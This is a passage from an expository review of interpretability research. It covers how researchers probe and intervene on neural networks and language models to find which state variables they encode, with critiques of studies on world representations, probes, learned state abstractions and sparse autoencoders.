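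Li and colleagues then added "*o*₁ and *o*₂" to the high-level model as a separate variable, *o*₄, and repeated the procedure. Distributed alignment search found a nearly perfect alignment for *o*₄ in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs again using the weaker alignment, *o*₁ was always false in one of the groups. They therefore divided *o*₄ into *o*₁ and *o*₂, and a separate search found *o*₁ at the same place in layer 5. They conclude that the model computes the formula as written, and not "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)", which gives the same output for every input.

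Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the high-level model from scratch, which somewhat overstates what the procedure does. It sorts the inputs into groups, but a person still has to recognise what the members of each group share. Here the researchers already had labels for *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃. They acknowledge that the method depends on how the analyst has specified the task, and that they tested mostly simple hypotheses about one variable.

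### Sorting inputs in larger language models

The method also produced clear groups in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt had ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by tracking the position of the relevant statement. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. Sorting the inputs showed that the hypothesis held mainly for the first three statements and the last, and failed for the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by checking each position. Swaps were 90% accurate on inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% accurate on inputs selected by one that used features from the model's activations.

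The last experiment concerned a city's language, which usually coincides with its country and often with its continent. Li and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to look for activations that represent a city's language but not its country, continent, coordinates or time zone. The alignment was only 14.3% accurate on new examples. Sorting the inputs produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy, and a remainder where swapping activations mostly failed.

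The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because swaps between cities with the same language should change nothing, so swapping irrelevant activations would also pass. The logic task's smaller group has a similar problem, because its output is always true. Success in the statement task is more informative, because its group includes four positions and many of the swaps should change the answer. An analyst who finds a group where swaps work should check that the variable varies within it.

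### Ways to separate confounded variables

The most direct way to separate two variables is to alter the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. The alteration should change as little else as possible, since a side effect can distort the result, as the disappearing red lines show. It also helps to measure whether the agent remains competent, because its choice of object means little if it is wandering about. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how long agents took to reach an object, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

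Newer environments include this variation by design. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 by 8 mazes in which the goal is one of 12 objects, made from three colours and four shapes. Some mazes also contain a distractor that earns no reward. If the goal is a red cross, an agent can't identify it by colour alone when the distractor is a red ring, or by shape alone when the distractor is a blue cross.

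If the analyst doesn't know which variables are confounded, software may be able to suggest candidates. Armstrong and colleagues' method compared images from new CoinRun levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Aligned AI, where two of the researchers work, owns the method, and its details are not public.

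Counterfactual pairs are useful for examining activations. The two inputs in a pair differ in one variable and match in everything else, such as the same maze with the cheese in two places. If the activations change, the cheese's position must be responsible. A second pair should keep the cheese fixed and change the walls, because activations that respond to the cheese may also respond to other things.

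Probes need to be tested on data where the variables disagree. Suppose two yes-or-no variables agree on 95% of the data, and a probe for the first is 95% accurate. If the probe actually reads the second variable, it will be wrong on all of the remaining 5% and nowhere else. If it reads the first variable imperfectly, its mistakes will probably be spread over all the data, and it will still be right most of the time where the variables disagree. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes a related comparison between ordinary probes for a concept and probes deliberately trained to detect features that merely accompany it. It finds that ordinary probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

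If a probe fails this test, the network may still encode the first variable along with the second. The analyst should fit a new probe on data in which the two variables are independent. When such data are scarce, it can help to whiten the activations first, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that this can make probes substantially less dependent on misleading correlations, even when the correlations are unknown. But if two variables match on every example, whitening can't show which one the labels refer to.

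An analyst can occasionally tell which variable an agent uses by reading its policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a small decision tree instead of a neural network. In one environment, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Most neural networks can't be read this way, so an analyst who has no inputs on which the two variables differ should report both as possible descriptions.

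## Do trained models represent the whole state of the world or only what the task needs?

Candidate variables may be too fine or too coarse even when an analyst can tell them apart. If a network keeps only what its task requires, probes for every detail of its surroundings will mostly fail, and the analyst may conclude that it does not represent its surroundings at all. Research on language models had already produced conflicting results. Some researchers could decode the condition of the objects in a text from a model's activations, while others could decode little of this in a similar but harder test.

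Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, suggested that the contradictions arose because a task doesn't always require the full state. They designed a planning task in which each level of state abstraction has its own variables, and probed for all of them.

### Moving objects between containers

In the main task, a language model reads a description of a row of containers, the objects in them and the arrangement it should produce. It then writes a list of actions, choosing from stepping left or right, picking up an object, and putting one down.

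| Container | Contents now | Desired contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket A | car, key | car |
| Basket A | creature, letter | creature |
| Basket B | beer | nothing |
| Crate A | coat | coat, beer |
| Basket C | crown | crown |

The agent should end up holding any object that the desired arrangement leaves out, so it has to pick up the letter and the key and move the beer.

The full state includes everything in the description. To predict future states, an analyst can drop the containers' names, because no action affects them, but has to keep the location of every object, including the crown. To compare the long-term value of actions, the analyst can also drop the crown and keep only the agent's position, what it holds, what is in the container beside it, the next object to handle and the containers it still has to visit. To choose the next action, the agent only needs to know the next object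 (the letter) and where it is (in the container beside the agent). These levels follow the formal hierarchy of state abstractions described earlier.

Li and colleagues tested several families of language models, including Llama, Mistral and Phi-3. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 3% of the problems. After fine-tuning, or further training on the task, it solved 88%. They then trained small two-layer networks as probes on the activations at the end of the text, where the model predicts its next word. They rescaled each probe's score so that 0% is no better than guessing based on how common each answer is, and 100% is perfect. The table shows the scores for Llama 2.

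| Variable | Coarsest purpose that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | full description | 21% | 18% |
| Current contents of every container | predicting future states | 4% | 8% |
| Desired contents of every container | predicting future states | 11% | 11% |
| Objects the agent should end up holding | predicting future states | 7% | 6% |
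| Agent's position | valuing actions | 17% | 98% |
| Objects the agent holds now | valuing actions | 32% | 29% |
| Contents of the container beside the agent | valuing actions | 44% | 91% |
| Containers still to visit | valuing actions | 0% | 59% |
| Next object to handle | choosing the next action | 12% | 80% |
| Where the next object is | choosing the next action | 18% | 92% |

Fine-tuning made most of the goal-oriented variables much easier to decode and hardly changed the others. The exception among the goal-oriented variables is what the agent currently holds, which stayed near 30% even though the agent needs it to estimate the value of its actions. Li and colleagues seem generous in counting it among the variables they recovered successfully.

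For a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that solved 89% of the problems, the average probe score was 88% for the variables that determine the next action and 73% for those that determine the value of actions. For the variables in the full state, the average was 28.5%, and it would have been about 14% without the agent's position. An analyst who probed only for the full state would have missed the improvement and might have concluded that the model plans without representing its surroundings.

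Li and colleagues also changed what the task required. In the original task, the objects' colours were irrelevant and probes could not decode them. In a new version, the agent sometimes had to paint an object a different colour. After fine-tuning on this version, the score for whether a nearby object *lacked* a given colour rose from 0% to 38%, but the score for the colours themselves was still only 2%. An analyst who had guessed that the model would now encode "colour" would again have chosen the wrong variable. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a program search to write the state variables, similarly reports that the information they retain varies between tasks.

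### Information elsewhere in the network

The model may have kept track of the objects despite the low scores. When Li and colleagues instead gave the probe the activations at the words for an object, it identified the object's container with a score of about 95%. This is not surprising, because the prompt names each object beside its container. But later layers can retrieve this information through attention, so the model may not need to copy it to the end of the text.

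In the same experiment, a probe given only the activations at an object's own words scored 42% on whether the object was in the container beside the agent. Adding the activations at the end of the text raised the score to 92%. The model had apparently combined the objects' locations with the agent's position to work out what was within reach. A claim that a model "discards" part of the state therefore needs to specify which activations the researcher probed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

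### Comparing histories instead of activations

A probe's result can depend on how the analyst labels the state, as it did in Othello. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses only a model's predictions. The paper describes the world as a finite set of states, with rules for which moves are possible in each state and where each move leads. If two sequences of moves end in the same state, a model that has learned these rules should allow the same continuations after both. If they end in different states, the model should allow at least one continuation after only one of them.

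Checking only the next move is not enough to show that a model represents the whole state. Suppose the key-and-door agent is in the centre of the room. It can step in any direction with or without the key, so the next step doesn't distinguish the two states. But "right, right, down, down, open the door" is possible only with the key. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a variant of Connect Four with 1,000 rows in which play continues until the board is full. A model that chooses one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states without encoding anything about the board.

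Their two measures work as follows:

- Compression tests two histories that end in the same state. The model fails if it allows any of the sampled continuations after one history but not the other.
- Distinction tests two histories that end in different states. Recall is the share of the shortest continuations that really separate the states that the model also allows after only the correct history. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate them.

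If *B* is the set of shortest continuations that are possible after history 1 but not history 2, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the sets that the model allows after each, then

recall = (number of continuations in *B* and *M*₁ but not *M*₂) / (number in *B*)

A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments.

### Taxi routes and Othello games

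Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
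|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The usual tests suggest that all three models represent the taxi's location. But the new measures suggest that the first two use this information inconsistently, and that even the third often treats two routes to the same state differently.

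These differences affected how well the models handled detours. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new journeys, but when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, it reached the destination by a valid route only 8% of the time. The model trained on random walks still succeeded every time. It was trained on far more data than the other two, but its number of parameters alone does not explain its advantage, because the "traffic" model had the same number and succeeded only 3% of the time.

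The test is demanding, and it measures more than whether a model has a map. A model trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it could have low recall even with a perfect map. Its low compression is harder to explain this way, because the best way onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination. However, the test histories were random walks, which were not in this model's training data. The results also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model's compression rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

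Vafa and colleagues also tested the original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and its play broke down when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The two networks had looked similar when judged only on whether their moves were legal. Larger language models had trouble too. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fully determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 for compression. *Tracking World States with Language Models* takes a similar approach to chess, comparing the legal moves that follow from predicted and actual positions.

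### Which states a model groups together

If a model does not distinguish all the states, it may still group them in a systematic way. In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for these groups by teaching trained models new tasks from very little data. They assigned each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labelled histories, and examined its predictions *ŷ* for other histories. They repeated this with many random labellings and measured

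respecting state = *P*(*ŷ*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*′) | *x* and *x*′ end in the same state)

distinguishing state = *P*(*ŷ*(*x*) ≠ *ŷ*(*x*′) | *x* and *x*′ end in different states)

and reported both on a scale where 0 means an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. The analyst doesn't have to choose between "black" and "mine" for this test, because it depends only on whether two histories end in the same state. The analyst still has to decide which differences between situations make them different states.

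After fine-tuning on the same small tasks, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while a transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board state on new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models grouped states by which moves were possible next. In a corridor of five squares, for example, an agent cannot step left at the left end or right at the right end. The three middle squares allow the same moves, so a model that groups squares this way has three groups instead of five. In both corridors and Othello, every model's predictions were more similar for two states with the same legal moves than for two states with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the Othello board, it often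 got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

Li, Cao and Cheung suggest that a probe's success in Othello may not show that a network has learned a general model of the game, because most of the board can be worked out from the legal moves. But the wrong boards with the right legal moves show that different boards can have the same legal moves. Linear probes could read nearly every square from Othello-GPT, so it seems to encode more than the current legal moves require. Its training may still explain this, because the network also has to predict later moves, which can depend on discs that do not affect the next one.

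The 2025 results do not directly contradict the random-game network's high scores in 2024, because the 2024 test examined the task the network had learned, while the follow-up examined how networks generalise to a new one. A network could keep track of the board to predict moves without making every square easy to use for another task. The newly trained networks may also have been weaker, since their top prediction was legal only about 90% of the time, while the original network almost never predicted an illegal move.

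### A language model that reads a map

Agents based on language models can also receive the whole state as text, which makes it easier to check what they retain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received a complete map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal, then reasoned in writing and chose a direction. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

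The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Each probe used these activations and the coordinates of one square to predict whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe was right for 75.7% of squares and a linear one for 39.1%. The non-linear probe found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but was less successful with walls. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even on the largest grids its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

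Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the comparison doesn't support this. The linear probe computes a score for each type of square:

score = **w**·**h** + *ax* + *by* + *c*

Here **h** is the list of activations, *x* and *y* are the coordinates, and each type has its own **w**, *a*, *b* and *c*. Within one grid, **h** is fixed, so the probe can divide the grid into at most five convex regions, one for each type. It could not reproduce a scattered pattern of walls even if the network encoded every wall linearly. A separate linear probe for each square, as in the Othello experiments, would be a fairer test. The probes for distance to the goal do not take the coordinates as input, and there the linear probes did about as well as the non-linear ones. The linear probes had an *R*² of 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.36 to 0.40 for the non-linear probes,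 and all were off by about three steps on average.

After reasoning, one probe's accuracy on the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy on the next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe got all of the next five actions right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since an agent crossing open space often repeats the same step. Still, the overall pattern resembles that of the container task, in which the activations just before an action mostly contained what the model needed to choose it. An analyst who probed only after the reasoning would have underestimated how much of the map the model encodes.

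### Did a mistaken map cause the errors?

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given the map they had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the actions that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in fairly open grids. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

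This is probably too generous to the decoded maps. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would often make a wrong action look right. The decoded maps also predicted the agent's behaviour less well than the real grid did. On the decoded maps, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal, compared with about 87% in the real grid. Of the actions that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right in the real grid, depending on the grid's size. Many of the errors in these maps therefore seem to come from the probe, not the agent.

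Interventions did not confirm that the model used the decoded information. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer never altered the action in 456 attempts. Changing all the layers at once did alter it, but apparently only at the words that describe the grid or just before the action, not at the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map. This is again compatible with the model retrieving details from the original text as needed.

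The agent also responded to keys when its task did not require them. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An analyst who chose variables using only the stated task would have left out the key's position and failed to predict these choices. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The "task" that shapes a language model's representations includes its earlier training as well as its current instructions.

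### Maps and routes in small transformers

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) tested how training affects the level of detail by training versions of GPT-2-small on 4 by 4 grids. The squares had arbitrary two-letter names that changed with every sequence, so the network had to work out the layout from the moves. One network learned to predict random walks. Another saw a walk that visited every square once and learned to give the shortest route between two squares. The researchers then further trained a copy of the second network on random walks that revealed only part of the grid.

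In the random-walk network, a linear probe decoded the squares' coordinates well by layer 8 (*R*² of about 0.93). To check whether the network could work from this map alone, the researchers erased the activations for all earlier directions, such as "NORTH", and asked it to complete a loop. For loops of four or more steps, it almost always failed when they erased them in early layers and always succeeded when they erased them from layer 8 onwards. By then it had combined the directions into a position and no longer needed them.

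Both shortest-route networks relied on the directions in every layer, and erasing the directions at later layers only gradually reduced the harm to performance. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these networks follow the path step by step instead of building a stable map. The shortest-route networks also generalised less well than the random-walk network, which was 98.3% accurate at predicting the next step on 5 by 5 grids. The first shortest-route network was perfect on its training task but found only 3.6% of routes between opposite edges of a 5 by 5 grid. The version with extra training found 78% of them, although it still depended on the directions.

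The first shortest-route network must somewhere distinguish between squares on opposite sides of the grid's centre line, because it gives correct routes to both squares in such a pair. It seemed to encode them almost identically in a plot, but the plot shows only the two directions in which the activations vary most.

The random-walk network's map changed form in the last two layers, where the activations grouped squares by the moves they allowed. Each corner had its own group, edge squares with the same available moves shared a group, and all the central squares formed one group. Vafa and colleagues suspected the same grouping in their models. A researcher would correctly report a map after examining layer 8 and a list of possible moves after examining layer 12.

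### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different tasks and different parts of a network. *From Tokens to States* (2026) claims that language models develop representations far richer than their training objective requires, and cites the Othello probes as the clearest demonstration. The container experiments seem to show the opposite, but they examined what a model needed at one moment for one goal, whereas an Othello network has to predict a whole game. A rich representation also isn't necessarily useful to the model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that models may build representations from the prompt but be unable to use them in later predictions.

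The studies found different effects of exploration. Random walks produced more map-like behaviour in the Manhattan models and in the small transformers. But when Li, Cao and Cheung added random legal moves to the action sequences on which they fine-tuned Llama 3, the average score for the variables that predict future states fell slightly, from 30.6% to 27.4%.

The difference may lie in what the models had to predict. To predict a random walk through a grid, a network needs information about which moves are possible from every square and where they lead. In the container task, even a model trained on wandering sequences only had to produce actions, and it could look up the objects' original locations in the prompt. That model had also learned from a lot of other text before the researchers fine-tuned it on only 10,000 examples. A clearer test would train two copies of the same network on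 the same wandering sequences, one to predict only the actions and the other to predict the contents of the containers as well. If only the second copy encoded the full state at the end of the text, what the models had to predict would explain the difference better than exploration does.

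## Can the variables be found without an analyst naming them first?

In the container task, Li, Cao and Cheung had to write down variables at several levels of detail before they could find out which ones the model encoded. Sorting inputs into groups can reveal that a hypothesis lacks a variable, but someone has to propose the hypothesis first. Several newer methods leave more of this work to an algorithm. Some pick variables from a long list, while others learn them as part of the agent or search for them in a trained network.

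### Picking from a list

Raman and colleagues start with a list of yes-or-no concepts and choose *k* of them, so that an agent that receives only those concepts plays as well as possible. Testing every subset would mean training a new policy for each one. They also prove that finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection, relies on an ordinary agent that has already learned the task:

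1. Let the agent play, and record the states it visits.
2. Train a separate network to estimate the value of each action in each state.
3. For each pair of states, find the largest difference in the value of any action, *D*(*s*, *s*′) = max |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|.
4. Choose the *k* concepts that minimise the total of *D* over all pairs they fail to separate. They must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the agent prefers different actions.
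5. Train a new policy that receives only the chosen concepts.

In the ring of four states described earlier, "even" leaves a total of 0 and "divisible by 3" leaves 3.8, so the algorithm would pick "even".

The fourth step can be fast even with a long list, because most combinations of concepts never occur. The list for the video game Pong has 228 concepts, but the agent encountered only 1,951 distinct combinations in 200,000 steps, and the selection took less than ten minutes.

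Raman and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the *k* concepts with the smallest possible ε, the quantity in the loss bound, if it separates pairs strictly in order of their distance. They dropped this requirement in their experiments because it lowered the scores in one environment, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

They kept a quarter of the concepts in each of five environments and compared the results with those from three simpler rules, including random choice. When the policy received the true value of each concept, its score was 159% above the best alternative in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It was 44% above in an insulin-dosing simulation, 28% in a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, and 5% in a boxing game.

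The algorithm did poorly in Pong, but it was among the best when a network estimated the concepts from the screen. Raman and colleagues suggest that the chosen concepts make better use of uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the policy received the network's raw scores instead of a yes or no. A raw score for "the ball is above the middle" may also reveal how far above it is, which would give the policy more information than the concept's name suggests.

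In MiniGrid, the algorithm kept 11 of the 44 concepts on the list. On average, these included three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces and one of the two for whether the door is open. Two of the simpler rules never chose the direction concepts. The list didn't include "has key". The nearest candidates were the key's coordinates, which might serve as a substitute if they change when the agent picks it up. If an analyst leaves an important variable off the list, the algorithm can only find the best replacement among the others.

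Raman and colleagues also compared their method with human choices, using a standard collection of bird photographs that comes with 312 concepts. Most earlier research used 112 that people had selected. The algorithm picked the same 112, and with 80 it came within 0.6% of the manual selection's performance. But the rule that picks the concepts that vary most also chose the same 112. The bird test therefore shows that software can replace this manual choice, but gives no reason to think the method worked because it compares decisions.

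The method builds a new, interpretable policy and doesn't examine the original agent's activations. It uses the agent's action values to estimate which distinctions the task requires, but a network could encode or use others. An analyst could still use the method to decide which variables to probe for first.

### Letting a language model write the variables

An analyst doesn't need a list if a language model can propose the variables. Language-model agents usually receive a record of everything they have seen and done so far, and this record grows with each step. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* replaces it with a short state that a computer program updates:

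*s*ₜ = φ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁)

Here *s*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state, *o*ₜ is the new observation, *a*ₜ₋₁ is the last action, and φ is a Python program. The agent receives the task and *s*ₜ, but not the full record.

A language model writes φ by trial and error. It starts with a program that collects the history, then makes new programs by revising one or combining two. When a new program makes the agent fail, a second copy of the language model compares the failed attempt with one in which the agent had the full record, and suggests what information was missing. A program is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate and reads less text than with the first program. Shorter states score better. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, doesn't change during the search.

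The researchers tried this on ten kinds of task in two text-based worlds, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The programs reduced the text the agent had to read by up to 71%. Over three runs of 254 new tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the programs and 80.2% with the full record, a difference well within the margin of error. It succeeded 71.9% of the time with a record of only the most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the program's state.

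People can read the resulting variables directly. When the task is to find an object and put it somewhere, the program stores the agent's location, the object it holds, the places it has searched and the current phase of the task, among other things. These variables combine the two vocabularies for the key-and-door room, because "held object" is a fact about the world, like "has key", while "phase" resembles "current subgoal". For two of the ten kinds of task, though, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

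The researchers hid one group of fields at a time to find out which variables the agent needed. The program kept updating its full state, but the agent saw a copy without that group. The researchers also counted how often the agent referred to each group in its written reasoning or its actions. The table gives each group's share of those references and the percentage-point change in success rate when that group was hidden.

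| Hidden group | References, ALFWorld | References, ScienceWorld | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the task | 2.4% | 11.1% | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | 10.5% | 10.9% | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | 20.4% | 0.0% | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | 21.0% | 42.5% | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | 2.8% | 13.4% | −10.0 |
| Objects held | 3.8% | 4.8% | −8.5 |
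| Current location | 16.3% | 7.3% | −5.2 |
| Target of the task | 22.8% | 10.0% | +0.5 |

How often the agent mentions a variable is a poor guide to how much the agent depends on it. In ALFWorld, the agent mentioned the target most often, but hiding it made no measurable difference because the task description already contained it. The agent rarely mentioned its progress, but hiding that hurt performance the most overall. In tasks that involved cleaning an object, hiding the record of which objects were already clean reduced the success rate from 73% to 4%. The agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

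The sizes of these effects are only roughly comparable, since each group appears in a different set of tasks. A small effect also doesn't mean a variable is irrelevant, because the agent may be able to work it out from the remaining fields. If a program for the key-and-door room stored both "has key" and "current subgoal", hiding either might have no effect.

The variables are part of the text the agent reads, and the experiment doesn't show how its network encodes them. But the agent no longer has the full record, so anything it knows about earlier steps must come from this text, and in that respect the evidence is stronger than a successful probe. The variables are also defined relative to one agent. When the researchers gave the ALFWorld programs unchanged to another model, Qwen-3.5-397B, its overall success rate did not differ measurably from its rate with the full record. But its success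 rate fell from 95% to 84% on one kind of task, and the researchers recommend repeating the search for each new agent.

### Slots that receive their names afterwards

A program's variables have readable names because a language model wrote them, but agents can also learn variables that have no names at first. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent sees only part of the map. Each agent's network uses 16 "concept slots" to summarise what it has observed, and calculates the value of every action from those slots.

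Each slot has a probability *p* that its concept is present, and two lists of 16 numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The network mixes the lists:

**c** = *p* **c**⁺ + (1 − *p*) **c**⁻

Nobody labels the slots. Training encourages the network to maximise reward, to store enough information in the slots to reconstruct each agent's observation and the state of the whole battle, and to make the slots' next values predictable.

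The researchers named the slots after training. They measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the features of one enemy. Then they matched each part with a different slot to maximize the total strength. On a map with three agents and five enemies, this named 11 of the 16 slots, including "enemy unit 1 tracking" and "self-state".

The method still relies on an analyst's list, which is now the 11 parts of the observation. Matching slots to these parts always produces 11 names, even if some slots mix several parts or store something else. It could not produce a name such as "the team is retreating", because no part of the observation corresponds to that. Training also favours this kind of match, because it makes the slots reconstruct the observation.

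Sun and colleagues then fixed one slot's probability at 0 or 1 for whole battles. The team won all ten battles when no slot was fixed. The table shows the share of ten battles it won with each change.

| Name of the slot | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Self-state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Last action | 60% | 90% |
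| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Unit type | 80% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Several slots clearly matter to the team's play. Small differences in the table mean little, because a team that wins 75% of its battles in the long run would still win ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The results don't confirm the names. All five enemies are the same type of unit, but the agents lost every battle when the slot for enemy 3 was fixed at 0, and only three when the slot for enemy 5 was fixed at 0. The three agents are also all of one type, so the "unit type" slot should have had nothing to record, yet they lost two or three battles out of ten when it was fixed. These losses may be due to chance, or the slot may record something besides unit type. The intervention is also hard to interpret. Both lists of numbers depend on what the agent has observed,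 so fixing *p* at 0 does not remove the slot's information about the battle.

To test a name, a researcher needs a more specific prediction than "the team will do worse". For example, if a slot tracks enemy 1, replacing its contents with those from a battle where that enemy is somewhere else should make the agents aim or move differently towards that enemy and no other. Sun and colleagues report one observation that supports a name. During one battle, the slot for enemy 1 was more active when that enemy was close, became less active as it moved away, and was much less active when it died, but a slot that responded to any nearby enemy might have behaved similarly.

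The analyst also has to choose the number of slots. Reducing it to eight sharply lowered performance on a difficult map. Using 24 slots helped on complex maps but made little difference on small ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

The state programs and the concept slots are both parts of the agent. To find variables in an existing network, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's activations from a small number of active units. For activations **h**, it computes

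**f** = max(0, **Wh** + **b**)

**ĥ** = **Df** + **c**

and training minimises |**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction **ĥ**, and the second penalises activity in the units **f**. There are usually many more units than numbers in **h**, but only a few are active for any input. Each column of **D** is a direction of length 1 in the original network's activations. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate a unit and gives it a name.

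The result is hard to judge without knowing which variables the autoencoder should have found. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses networks trained on Othello and chess, where researchers can list properties of the board such as "there is a knight on F3". One measure scores how well the best single unit predicts each property, and another scores how much of the board the units can reconstruct. The autoencoders found many of the properties but did not match linear probes, which were trained with the labels.

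Part of the difficulty is that the penalty on activity can favour different variables from the ones the network uses. Suppose the key-and-door agent encodes "has key" as a direction **u** and "door open" as a direction **v**, at right angles and each of length 1. Its activations for the three stages are then 0, **u** and **u** + **v**. An autoencoder could assign one unit to each variable, but both units would be active once the door was open, for a total activity of 2. It could instead assign one unit to **u** and another to the diagonal between **u** and **v**:

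| Stage | Units for **u** and **v** | Units for **u** and the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pick-up | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Key in hand, door shut | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Door open | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total activity in the last stage | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reproduce the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training will favor it. Its units stand for "key in hand, door shut" and "door open". These match the subgoals "open the door" and "leave", so an analyst could conclude that the network tracks subgoals, although in this example it encodes two facts about the room.

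The same effect would lower the score for "has key". If the last two stages are equally common, the first unit is active in only half of the cases where the agent has the key, so its recall is 0.5. It is never active when the agent lacks the key, so its precision is 1. Its F1 score is therefore 0.67, even though a linear probe could decode "has key" perfectly from the same activations.

Researchers can score an autoencoder on a board game only because someone has already listed the board's properties. The choice of labels matters as much here as it does for probes. If an Othello network encodes squares as "mine" and "yours", it could have a perfect unit for each square, and those units could still get mediocre scores against the labels "black" and "white".

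### Recovering a causal model without labels

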